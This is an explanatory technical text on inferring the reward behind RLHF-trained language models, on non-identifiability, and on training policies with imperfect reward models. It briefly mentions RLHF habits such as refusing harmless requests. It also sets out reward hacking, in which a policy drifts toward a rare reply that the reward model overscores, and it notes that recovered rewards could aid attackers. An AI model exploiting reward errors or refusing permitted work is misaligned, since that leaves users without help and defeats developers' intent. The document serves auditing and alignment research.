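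Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the new policy will do about as well as the expert, and the Lunar Lander players could not demonstrate a landing. A labeller can often recognise success at a task they cannot do. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, though nobody could have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the robot's joints. But in the Atari game Q*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because a clip of a second or two is too short for a person to tell whether the player is doing well.

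## Inferring the reward behind an already trained model

When the expert policy is a language model, a researcher can sometimes compare its behaviour before and after RLHF, which is not possible with a human demonstrator. The researcher gives both versions the same prompts, collects their responses and looks for a reward that would explain how RLHF changed the model.

Most commercial developers keep their reward models private, so an outsider who could reconstruct one might find its flaws without the developer's help. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024) propose using the method to audit models, and warn that an easily recovered reward could also help an attacker.

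### Inverting the optimal policy

The formula for the optimal policy turns rewards into probabilities. Solving it for the reward runs the calculation backwards:

$$\frac{r}{\beta} = \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before. The second term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when we subtract one response's value from another's. In the three-reply example, where $\beta = 1$, the two sets of probabilities are enough to recover the reward differences.

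| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Log-ratio | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.36 | −1.03 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.97 | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.529 | 2.65 | 0.97 | 2.00 |

The true rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so the differences are exactly right. Maximum-entropy IRL, which does not use the earlier probabilities, gave only 0.49 and 1.08 for the same expert.

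The log-ratios could also serve as a reward unadjusted. They equal the true rewards minus 1.03, the value of $\log Z$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting the rewards of all replies to a prompt by the same amount changes neither the Bradley–Terry preferences nor the optimal policy.

The identity gives the reward only in units of $\beta$. A model trained on rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with $\beta = 10$ would have the same three probabilities. The developer can multiply by $\beta$ to recover the original rewards, but an outsider usually doesn't know its value.

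Anyone who can read both models' token probabilities can calculate the log-ratio by summing the log-ratios of the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this fact. They substitute $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on human comparisons, so the policy is also the reward model.

The log-ratio captures much of the behaviour a model learns in fine-tuning. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) added the log-ratio between the chat and base versions of a small model, token by token, to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. For instance, the log-ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models could steer the 70-billion-parameter base model. Across three model families, such combinations closed nearly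 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small chat model and the large chat model, as judged by GPT-4.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that every fine-tuned model is the optimal policy for its own log-ratio, however its developers trained it. The chat models in two of their three families had only supervised training on recorded conversations. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) extracts a token-by-token reward from models that also had only supervised training. So a reward that perfectly explains the change from one model to another exists even if nobody trained on a reward, and finding it is not evidence that the training maximised one.

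### Estimating the log-ratio from samples

An outsider can often collect a model's responses but not their probabilities. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) assume only this access and treat inferring the reward as a classification problem. For each prompt, they draw one response from the trained model and $K$ from the earlier model ($K = 4$ by default). They then train a network to score the trained model's response above the others.

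Suppose response $i$ came from the trained model $\pi$ and the others came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The probability of drawing this set of responses is

$$\pi(y_i \mid x) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \prod_{j=0}^{K} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)$$

The product on the right covers all the responses, so it has the same value whichever one came from the trained model. If every position is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it was response $i$ as that response's ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. By the formula for the optimal policy, each ratio equals $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. Every response in the set answers the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels as well. Writing $s$ for $r/\beta$, the chance is

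$$P(i \mid y_0, \dots, y_K) = \frac{\exp(s(x,y_i))}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \exp(s(x,y_j))}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that really came from the trained model, $y^+$, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(s(x,y^+))}{\exp(s(x,y^+)) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s(x,y_j^-))}\right]$$

Nobody has to compute $Z$. Beigi and colleagues include $\beta$ in their formula for the trained policy but drop it in the next step, so their network also estimates the reward in units of $\beta$.

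With $K = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the trained model's response as the preferred one. In the running example, the chance of drawing C from the trained model and A from the earlier one is 0.529 × 0.5, or 0.265. The chance of the reverse is 0.179 × 0.2, or 0.036. So if a pair consists of C and A, C came from the trained model with probability 88%, which is also how often Bradley–Terry labellers would prefer C to A. If the trained model is the optimal policy and $\beta = 1$, pairs with one response from each model are as good as human comparisons.

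Even the correct reward does not always score the trained model's reply higher. In the example, it scores that reply higher in 57% of pairs and lower in 15%, and the two replies are identical in the other 28%. A network that ranked every training pair correctly would therefore have memorised the pairs. If RLHF barely changed the model, even the correct reward does little better than chance on each pair, so a researcher needs many pairs.

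The sampling method matters too. At temperature zero, where a model always selects its most likely output, the earlier model would always give A and the trained one would always give C. The samples would show that C has a higher reward than A, but not how much higher, and they would contain nothing about B.

Beigi and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between their estimates and five known reward models.

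### An experiment on toxicity

Joselowitz and colleagues had earlier tried to recover a reward from RLHF-trained models, and knew of no previous attempt. The experiments in the final version of their paper, published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025, differ from those in the 2024 version.

The researchers used two small research models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both already tuned on a dialogue dataset. The true reward was a classifier trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They ran PPO with a KL penalty to make the models' output less toxic.

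To infer the reward, Joselowitz and colleagues froze the weights of a language model and trained only a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation into a score. The reward is therefore a weighted sum of features, as Abbeel and Ng assumed, with the features taken from the language model. However, Abbeel and Ng trained a new policy after every change to the reward weights, and their guarantee depends on that step. Joselowitz and colleagues skipped it because generating new text each time would take a lot of computation, and compared two fixed sets of text instead.

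Their loss depends on the score of a non-toxic text minus the score of a toxic one. In the 2024 version, the loss for a pair is the negative of this difference, multiplied by a penalty factor of 2 if the toxic text scored higher. The final version raises the penalty factor to 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, and adds minimum margins of the same sizes.

The 2024 loss is made of two straight lines, so it cannot measure a reward difference. Suppose B comes from the preferred side in 73% of its pairs with A, the rate expected if B's reward is higher by 1. Widening the gap by one unit lowers the loss by 1 in those pairs and raises it by 2 in the other 27%. The average loss falls by 0.19 however wide the gap already is, so the gap grows for as long as training continues. At 60%, the best gap would be zero. With the logistic loss, widening the gap helps less as the gap grows, so the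 gap settles at the right value. A minimum margin can stop the growth under the 2024 loss, but then the size of the gap reflects the margin the researchers chose.

The researchers tested the rewards on 500 held-out Jigsaw sentences, half of them toxic. Their "good" rewards were 84% accurate for the 70M model and 89% accurate for the 410M model. They also fitted "poor" rewards to text from a failed RLHF run, in which most toxicity scores barely changed. The poor 70M reward classified every sentence as non-toxic, so its accuracy was 50%. The poor 410M reward identified only 18% of the toxic sentences.

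They then repeated RLHF with each inferred reward, using 15 random seeds. They measured the toxicity of the resulting models on Jigsaw prompts and on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts for testing toxic output.

| Model and reward | Jigsaw toxicity ratio | Mean toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity probability, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, before RLHF | 0.056 | 0.157 | 12.4% |
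| 70M, true reward | 0.042 ± 0.004 | 0.131 ± 0.021 | 6.7 ± 0.4% |
| 70M, good inferred reward | 0.041 ± 0.005 | 0.127 ± 0.058 | 6.2 ± 1.0% |
| 70M, poor inferred reward | 0.088 ± 0.021 | 0.194 ± 0.073 | 16.5 ± 3.2% |
| 410M, before RLHF | 0.068 | 0.255 | 23.7% |
| 410M, true reward | 0.061 ± 0.006 | 0.219 ± 0.005 | 22.2 ± 1.2% |
| 410M, good inferred reward | 0.061 ± 0.005 | 0.221 ± 0.003 | 22.3 ± 0.6% |
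| 410M, poor inferred reward | 0.066 ± 0.012 | 0.236 ± 0.016 | 23.6 ± 0.5% |

For the 70M model, the good inferred reward worked as well as the true one. Both nearly halved the toxicity probability, while the poor reward raised it above its starting point.

The match at 410M is much weaker evidence. Training on the true reward had lowered the toxicity probability by only 1.5 percentage points, so the starting model would have nearly matched the result without any further training. The larger model's heavier KL penalty, 0.1 against 0.035, may partly explain the small change. Mean toxicity fell more clearly, from 0.255 to 0.219, and the good reward reproduced that fall. But the poor reward produced about half of it, despite missing four in five toxic sentences.

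### Labelled sentences in place of model outputs

These results would support recovery only if the researchers had inferred the good rewards from the behaviour of a trained model. Their description of the method calls for pairs of outputs from the models before and after RLHF, but the details of the final experiments suggest that they used labelled Jigsaw sentences instead. They divided these sentences into 1,500 for training and 500 for testing, and in each epoch they drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from "a pool of 1500". They write that they intended to learn a reward from "perfect demonstrations", and they attribute the good rewards to "perfect RLHF".

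So they almost certainly fitted the good rewards to labelled sentences, which stood in for the outputs of an imaginary RLHF run that removed all toxicity. A reward fitted this way is an ordinary toxicity classifier. Its accuracy shows that a linear layer on top of a Pythia model can learn to recognise toxic comments, and the retraining results show that such a classifier can replace another in RLHF. Neither result requires any information about the reward behind a trained policy.

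The poor rewards came from model outputs, but the training run behind those outputs had left almost no recoverable trace of its reward. The final version therefore never tests the case that matters most to an auditor, which is a successful RLHF run with an unknown reward.

The 2024 version comes closer. In it, Joselowitz and colleagues describe generating the pairs from the two models at temperature zero. Their best rewards classified 80% of texts correctly for the 70M model and 78% for the 410M model, but the 70M reward correlated only weakly with the true one. Accuracy also varied from below 30% to above 80% over 30 epochs of training. On a balanced test, 30% is worse than guessing and means that the reward usually scores toxic text higher. The researchers could pick the best epoch because they had labels, which an outsider auditing an unknown reward would not have. Retraining the 410M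 model on its inferred reward left it slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than before any RLHF (24.7% compared with 23.7%).

In the final version, eight rewards from different epochs of one 70M run performed similarly but differed in how harshly they scored toxic sentences and how generously they scored the rest. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose among the candidates or average them. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods that give a single, overconfident estimate.

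### More accurate than the true reward

The appendix to the final version compares the inferred rewards with both the human labels and the true reward. When scores above zero were counted as non-toxic, the good 410M reward correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic test sentences and 74.0% of the non-toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of 84.6%. The good 70M reward correctly classified 50% and 99.2%, for an overall accuracy of 74.6%. Both overall accuracies are lower than the headline ones, perhaps because of the threshold. Zero is an arbitrary threshold for a reward known only up to an additive constant, and it separates the 70M reward's scores badly, since toxic sentences averaged 1.07 and non-toxic ones 11.06.

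The 410M reward and the true reward classified only 72.0% of the test sentences the same way. The 410M reward was correct and the true reward wrong on 14.6%, and the opposite happened on the remaining 13.4%. The true reward's accuracy must therefore have been about 83.4%, slightly lower than that of the reward supposedly inferred from it.

The poor 70M reward agreed with the true reward on 64.2% of the same sentences by classing every one as non-toxic, so the 72% agreement is only about 8 points higher than that. The true reward therefore classed about 36% of the sentences as toxic, while the good 410M reward classed 61% as toxic.

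In one example, a comment tells someone to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ends with an insult. The true reward scored the comment 1.28 with the insult and 4.13 without it. The inferred 410M reward scored the same versions −8.74 and −2.27. The true reward therefore accepted both versions and was wrong about the one with the insult, while the inferred reward rejected both and was wrong about the one without it.

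The target in a recovery experiment is the true reward, including its mistakes. A policy trained on that reward has no other source of information about the Jigsaw labels, so a reward inferred from the policy should inherit many of the mistakes and agree with the true reward more often than with the labels. The inferred reward could be somewhat more accurate than the true reward, because a model fitted to a noisy teacher can average out random errors. But the 410M reward agreed with the labels far more often than with the true reward (84.6% compared with 72.0%). This is evidence against recovery, and it is the result we would expect if the researchers had fitted the reward to the labels.

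### Rewarding every difference between the models

Real model outputs would have caused a different problem, because a loss that favours the trained model's response over the earlier model's raises the score of anything that became more common during training, whether or not the true reward caused the increase.

In the toxicity experiment, most of the differences would have had little to do with toxicity. The 70M model's toxicity ratio on Jigsaw prompts was 0.056 before RLHF and 0.042 after. If this is the share of outputs that count as toxic, at least 90% of before-and-after pairs contain no toxic output. Training on those pairs would still raise the later response's score, which the network could do only by using other features, such as length, tone or recurring phrases.

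The running example shows how large the error can be. Suppose reply C comes in two forms, with and without an apology, which have the same true reward and each had probability 0.10 before training. The optimal policy would give each about 0.265. Suppose training instead happens to favour apologies and gives the two forms probabilities of 0.40 and 0.13. The total is still 0.53, but the log-ratio is 1.39 with the apology and 0.26 without it. The inferred reward for an apology is therefore 1.1, more than the difference between B and A, although its true value is zero.

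Something similar happened in a small demonstration by Joselowitz and colleagues, in which a model completed sentences with an adjective. The true reward was about 0.5 for any adjective on a non-toxic list, −0.5 for any on a toxic list, and 0 for a word on neither. Before RLHF, 500 completions contained 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 other words, many of them invented. After RLHF, 499 of the 500 were non-toxic, but the number of distinct non-toxic adjectives had fallen from 50 to 31, even though they all earned about the same reward. An inferred reward based on the log-ratio would score the adjectives the model stopped using below the ones it kept.

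The researchers compared the non-toxic outputs of the later model with only the toxic outputs of the earlier one. This selection removes most of the irrelevant differences, but it requires knowing what the true reward penalises. It also hides a real effect of that reward, which is that the invented words disappear.

Unintended differences have several sources. PPO may stop well short of the optimal policy, as it did in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, or reduce variety more than the reward justifies. The earlier model may not be the one RLHF started from. For example, Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models with both supervised learning and RLHF, so comparing them with the base models mixes the effects of the two. The inferred reward will also reflect any difference in sampling settings, such as a lower temperature for one model.

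*Learning from Failures* (2025) trains a reward more on the pairs it gets wrong. This does not by itself separate intended differences from unintended ones, and even the correct reward gets some pairs wrong.

Beigi and colleagues want a reward that explains the whole change in behaviour, and they accept that it may not be the one the developer used. They are looking for habits that RLHF introduced by accident, such as padding answers or refusing harmless requests. For that purpose, the 1.1 points for an apology are useful. A developer who trained a new model on the same reward would be rewarding it for apologising.

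## What behaviour cannot determine about the reward

More than one reward function would explain the model's behaviour equally well, even if RLHF had not distorted the model by favouring apologies and a researcher could draw unlimited samples from it. Researchers call this non-identifiability. Some differences between these reward functions do not affect a policy trained on them, but others can ruin it.

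### Constants and scale

Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a constant to the rewards of all replies to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, so if a reward model gives 7 to an answer about cooking and 2 to an answer about tax, that does not mean the cooking answer is better.

Behaviour also does not determine the scale of the reward. Suppose a labeller prefers one reply to another with probability $\sigma((r_1 - r_2)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ measures how noisy the labeller's choices are. A preference rate of 73% fits a reward difference of 1 with $\tau = 1$, or a difference of 10 with $\tau = 10$. The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets $\tau$ to 1, which fixes the scale by convention. In a trained model, $\beta$ plays the same role as $\tau$.

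Unlike an added constant, the scale of the reward changes the optimal policy in RLHF. Doubling the rewards at $\beta = 1$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the example, it raises C's optimal probability from 0.53 to 0.80 and the KL divergence from 0.32 to 0.92 nats. A developer can undo this by adjusting $\beta$, but only if the scale is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If labellers are more careful with arithmetic than with poetry, the same true difference in reward produces a larger inferred difference for arithmetic, and no single $\beta$ corrects the scale for both.

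### Potential-based shaping

Tasks with several steps leave more freedom, because reward can move from one step to another without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described the general pattern in 1999. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$. In the notation of *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), the shaped reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ is

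$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving there and loses it on leaving. After discounting, the gain and the loss are the same size, so they cancel. Over a long episode only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this preserves the order of all policies as well as the best one.

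Suppose a robot can be in a hall or a kitchen and chooses at each step where to be next. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. We assign the kitchen a potential of 10 and the hall a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 |
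| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 |

Under the original reward, the robot is rewarded for being in the kitchen. Under the shaped one, it gets a reward for entering, nothing for staying, and a penalty for leaving. Yet under both rewards, if the robot starts in the hall, going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 10, walking back and forth is worth 5.26, and never leaving the hall is worth 0. We therefore cannot tell from watching this robot whether it values being in the kitchen or getting there.

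Without the penalty for leaving, walking back and forth would be worth 52.6 and the robot would never settle. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the other half of the 1999 theorem, which is that apart from rescaling and constants, no other addition to the reward for a step is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment.

For a language model, each state is the text so far. If the potential is zero after the last token and there is no discounting, shaping changes the total reward of every reply to a prompt by the same constant, so the replies compare as before. But shaping can move reward freely between tokens. Whole replies therefore don't determine the reward for each token, and a researcher can't use them to infer which word RLHF encouraged.

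### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward cannot be detected from each kind of data, even in unlimited amounts. They then asked which changes do not matter for each use of the reward. Data are good enough for a use if none of the changes they leave undetected matter for that use.

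| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; any change to steps the agent can never reach |
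| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of episodes | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of complete episodes | At least those for noisy comparisons of complete episodes, and rescaling |

The rows for noisy data assume that the researcher knows how noisy the choices are. Comparisons of fragments determine the most because some of them compare a single step with no step, which fixes even the constant. RLHF data determine less than the row for noisy comparisons of complete episodes shows, because labellers only compare replies that share a prompt.

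If labellers never made mistakes, their choices would give only a ranking, with no preference rates to show how much better one reply is than another. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C give the same ranking as rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2, and without a KL penalty the best policy under both is to always give C. With the penalty at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives B 29% of the time under the first set of rewards and 50% under the second. A ranking is therefore enough to identify the best reply, but not to determine the optimal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty.

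Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough if the aim is only to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are the main exception, because a ranking does not determine whether a gamble is worth taking.

Using the reward in a different environment is much riskier. Suppose an agent runs a search that succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 10 for failure, so both explain the agent's decision to search. If a better search engine succeeds 90% of the time, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action's chances of leading to different outcomes change, the inferred reward can give that action any average. The result requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action, so it matters for agents that use tools, and much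 less for a chatbot whose single reply is the outcome.

### Watching the same agent in a second environment

A change of environment can also help, if a researcher can observe the agent's behaviour in both. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximise reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their policy. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. They proved that exactly one reward makes $\pi$ the optimal policy and $v$ its value:

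$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Since $v$ can take any value in each state, behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. In the two-room example, the reward has four numbers, but the policy has only two independent probabilities, one for each room.

If the researcher also observes an agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment, the reward must be consistent with both policies, which usually determines it up to one overall constant. In the two-room example, a second discount factor is enough. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the original and shaped rewards produce identical behaviour. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next step's reward affects the robot's choice, and with $\lambda = 1$ it would choose the kitchen 73% of the time under the original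 reward and over 99.99% of the time under the shaped one.

Cao and colleagues assume that the researcher knows $\lambda$; otherwise the scale of the reward is also undetermined. They also warn that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly equivalent. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a test that a researcher can run in advance. The test checks the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors, which is roughly the number of independent equations the two agents provide.

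Rolland and colleagues also found a case where no number of agents is enough to determine the reward. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, like the weather, the reward can contain an undetectable term that depends on that part. Prompts in RLHF fit this description, because one user's question doesn't depend on the model's reply to another user. Researchers therefore can't determine the constant for each prompt, however many models they observe, but this does no harm.

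Predicting behaviour under present conditions isn't enough for some purposes. Rolland and colleagues note that an economist estimating how investors would respond to a new tax on trades needs to know the investors' preferences as well as their past trades.

### Separating goals from irrationality

All these results assume that the researcher knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the process, however flawed, that turns the reward into a policy. A pair explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

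Every reward is then compatible with the behaviour, because the planner could be one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. As a result, any policy an assistant adopts has, under at least one of the possible rewards, at least half the largest possible regret.

Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are very simple. A person might have no goals and follow $\pi$ mechanically. The person might instead earn a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ prescribes and maximize that reward perfectly, or earn −1 for each of those actions and minimize the reward perfectly. Each explanation needs only a few more instructions than $\pi$ itself.

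An explanation of behaviour can combine a reward with a planner that chooses actions based on it. Reversing the signs of both gives another explanation of the same behaviour, and it is about as short. If a model usually chooses C from the options A, B and C, their rewards could be 0, 1 and 2, with a planner that favours higher rewards. The rewards could equally be 0, −1 and −2 if the planner reliably favours lower ones.

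Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They call this a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case. Human behaviour is complicated, so an explanation full of detail about goals and biases could still be the shortest program that produces it. A similar argument would seem to rule out finding the laws of physics by preferring simple theories, because a physicist can always move complexity between the laws and the initial conditions.

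The choice between two rewards that predict the same behaviour matters if someone plans to maximise one of them, whereas, according to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, physical theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. Maximising a reward and maximising its negative require opposite actions, and simplicity gives little reason to choose between the two rewards, so this part of the argument holds even if the conjecture is false.

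An assumption about people that goes beyond their behaviour does solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a few such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher knows the reward in some tasks. Using these assumptions, they trained a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated agents in a grid world, including overconfident and short-sighted ones. The rewards inferred this way could be better than those inferred by assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network's approximation. That loss may be smaller with today's networks.

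Nobody knows how many assumptions are needed to infer human preferences from behaviour. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case, in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let an algorithm learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests that researchers compare what people do with what they approve of. Different biases affect the two, so a disagreement between them is evidence of a bias.

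The problem already arises in RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred summaries copied from the source, perhaps because copying made accuracy quick to check. The model should copy only if the labellers valued copying and were not just taking a shortcut. Their choices are the same either way, and fitting a Bradley–Terry reward amounts to assuming that they valued copying. The problem is much smaller when the expert is a trained model, because a researcher who trained it knows which algorithm turned the reward into the policy.

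### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy in the intended use. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt is therefore harmless. Shaping is harmless if the environment stays the same, and a uniform error in scale is harmless if the developer adjusts $\beta$. Any measure of the distance between two rewards should be unaffected by these differences.

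The most harmful ambiguity concerns responses missing from the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons determine reward differences only among the responses they cover. A reward model still scores any text, by extrapolating from the responses it was trained on. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the network's internal representation determines which responses the reward model can tell apart. A new response with almost the same representation as a response in the training data gets almost the same score, however bad it is.

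Suppose the prompt has a fourth possible reply, D, which the reference policy gives with probability 0.001, and A's probability drops to 0.499. D's true reward is −5, but no labeller has seen D, and the reward model extrapolates to a score of 8. The model scores A, B and C perfectly, so its scores are correct for 99.9% of the reference policy's replies.

| Policy | Probability of D | Expected true reward |
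|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| Optimal at $\beta = 2$ | 3.4% | 0.82 |
| Optimal at $\beta = 1$ | 52% | −1.93 |
| Optimal at $\beta = 0.5$ | 99.8% | −4.99 |
| Optimal at $\beta = 1$, if the reference gives D once in 100,000 times | 1.1% | 1.28 |

The inferred reward is the same in every row. Training on it improves the policy at $\beta = 2$ but makes it much worse than no training at $\beta = 1$. Starting from a reference policy that gives D a hundred times less often makes $\beta = 1$ safe. Changing the prompts can have the same effect, since a reply that is rare for one set of prompts may be common for another. A developer who tested the reward model on the reference policy's replies would almost certainly miss the problem.

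D's score is extreme, but the error need not be large. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, where the worst, which is rare, scores 0.64 and the best scores 0.62. The reward still correlates with true quality on the starting model's outputs. A gap of 0.02 hardly matters under a substantial KL penalty, but as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the policy ends up giving the worst output almost every time.

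### Narrowing the set of rewards

Developers can reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward is easier to identify if it is a weighted sum of known features, and easier still if there are fewer features. But if the true reward depends on something other than those features, developers may confidently identify the wrong reward.

*Learning from Failures* proves that the set of possible rewards shrinks under stricter requirements on the pairs that a reward model gets wrong or scores almost equally. Any requirement that excludes some rewards shrinks the set, and the smaller set may not contain the true reward. Even the true reward gets some pairs wrong, so a requirement to get those pairs right would exclude it.

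Collecting new data is a safer way to reduce ambiguity about the reward than adding assumptions, provided the data cover what is missing. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other does not. However, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, so observing more environments is likely to help more than mixing demonstrations with comparisons. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a researcher who can choose the environments needs very few, and that the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

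For a single reply, the equivalent is to choose which responses people compare. Labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer A to D 99.3% of the time, so a few comparisons of the two would expose the error in D's score. But D is hard to find because the reference policy almost never produces it. A partly trained policy produces it far more often, which is a good reason to keep collecting comparisons during training.

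A developer can also keep a range of plausible rewards instead of one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises ordinary reward models for giving a single score without indicating its uncertainty. Suppose three reward models agree about A, B and C but give D scores of 8, 1 and −3. Training on their average of 2, or on the lowest score, would keep D's probability below 1% at $\beta = 1$.

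Bou and colleagues use the spread of such a distribution to measure non-identifiability, though only the spread in the score differences between replies affects training. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks with the same architecture and training data may extrapolate in the same way. If all three gave D a score of 8, the developer would see no uncertainty about that score.

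## Training a policy on the inferred reward

How much harm an error in the inferred reward does depends on how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores. Training normally starts from a copy of the reference policy and repeats the same step thousands of times:

1. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty, token by token.
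4. It estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the response turned out than expected at that point.
5. It adjusts the policy's weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

The program then discards the responses and generates new ones with the updated policy.

### One response worked by hand

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the usual reward for token $t$ of a response:

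$$\hat r_t = r_t^{\text{RM}} - \beta \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference policy. The first term is the reward model's score at the last token and zero at every other token. The second is each token's share of the KL penalty.

Suppose that partway through training, the policy gives replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. It has just generated C, which is four tokens long. C's score is 2 and $\beta = 1$. C's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, so its log-ratio is 0.41, divided among the tokens as follows.

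| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Predicted value | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 2.05 | 1.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rewards add up to 1.59, which is the score minus the log-ratio. The fourth token is slightly less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, so it gets a small bonus.

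The predicted values come from a value network, which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate the total reward still to come. Before the first token, the right prediction is the policy's average reward after the penalty, 0.87. The response's reward was 1.59, so the first token's advantage is 0.72.

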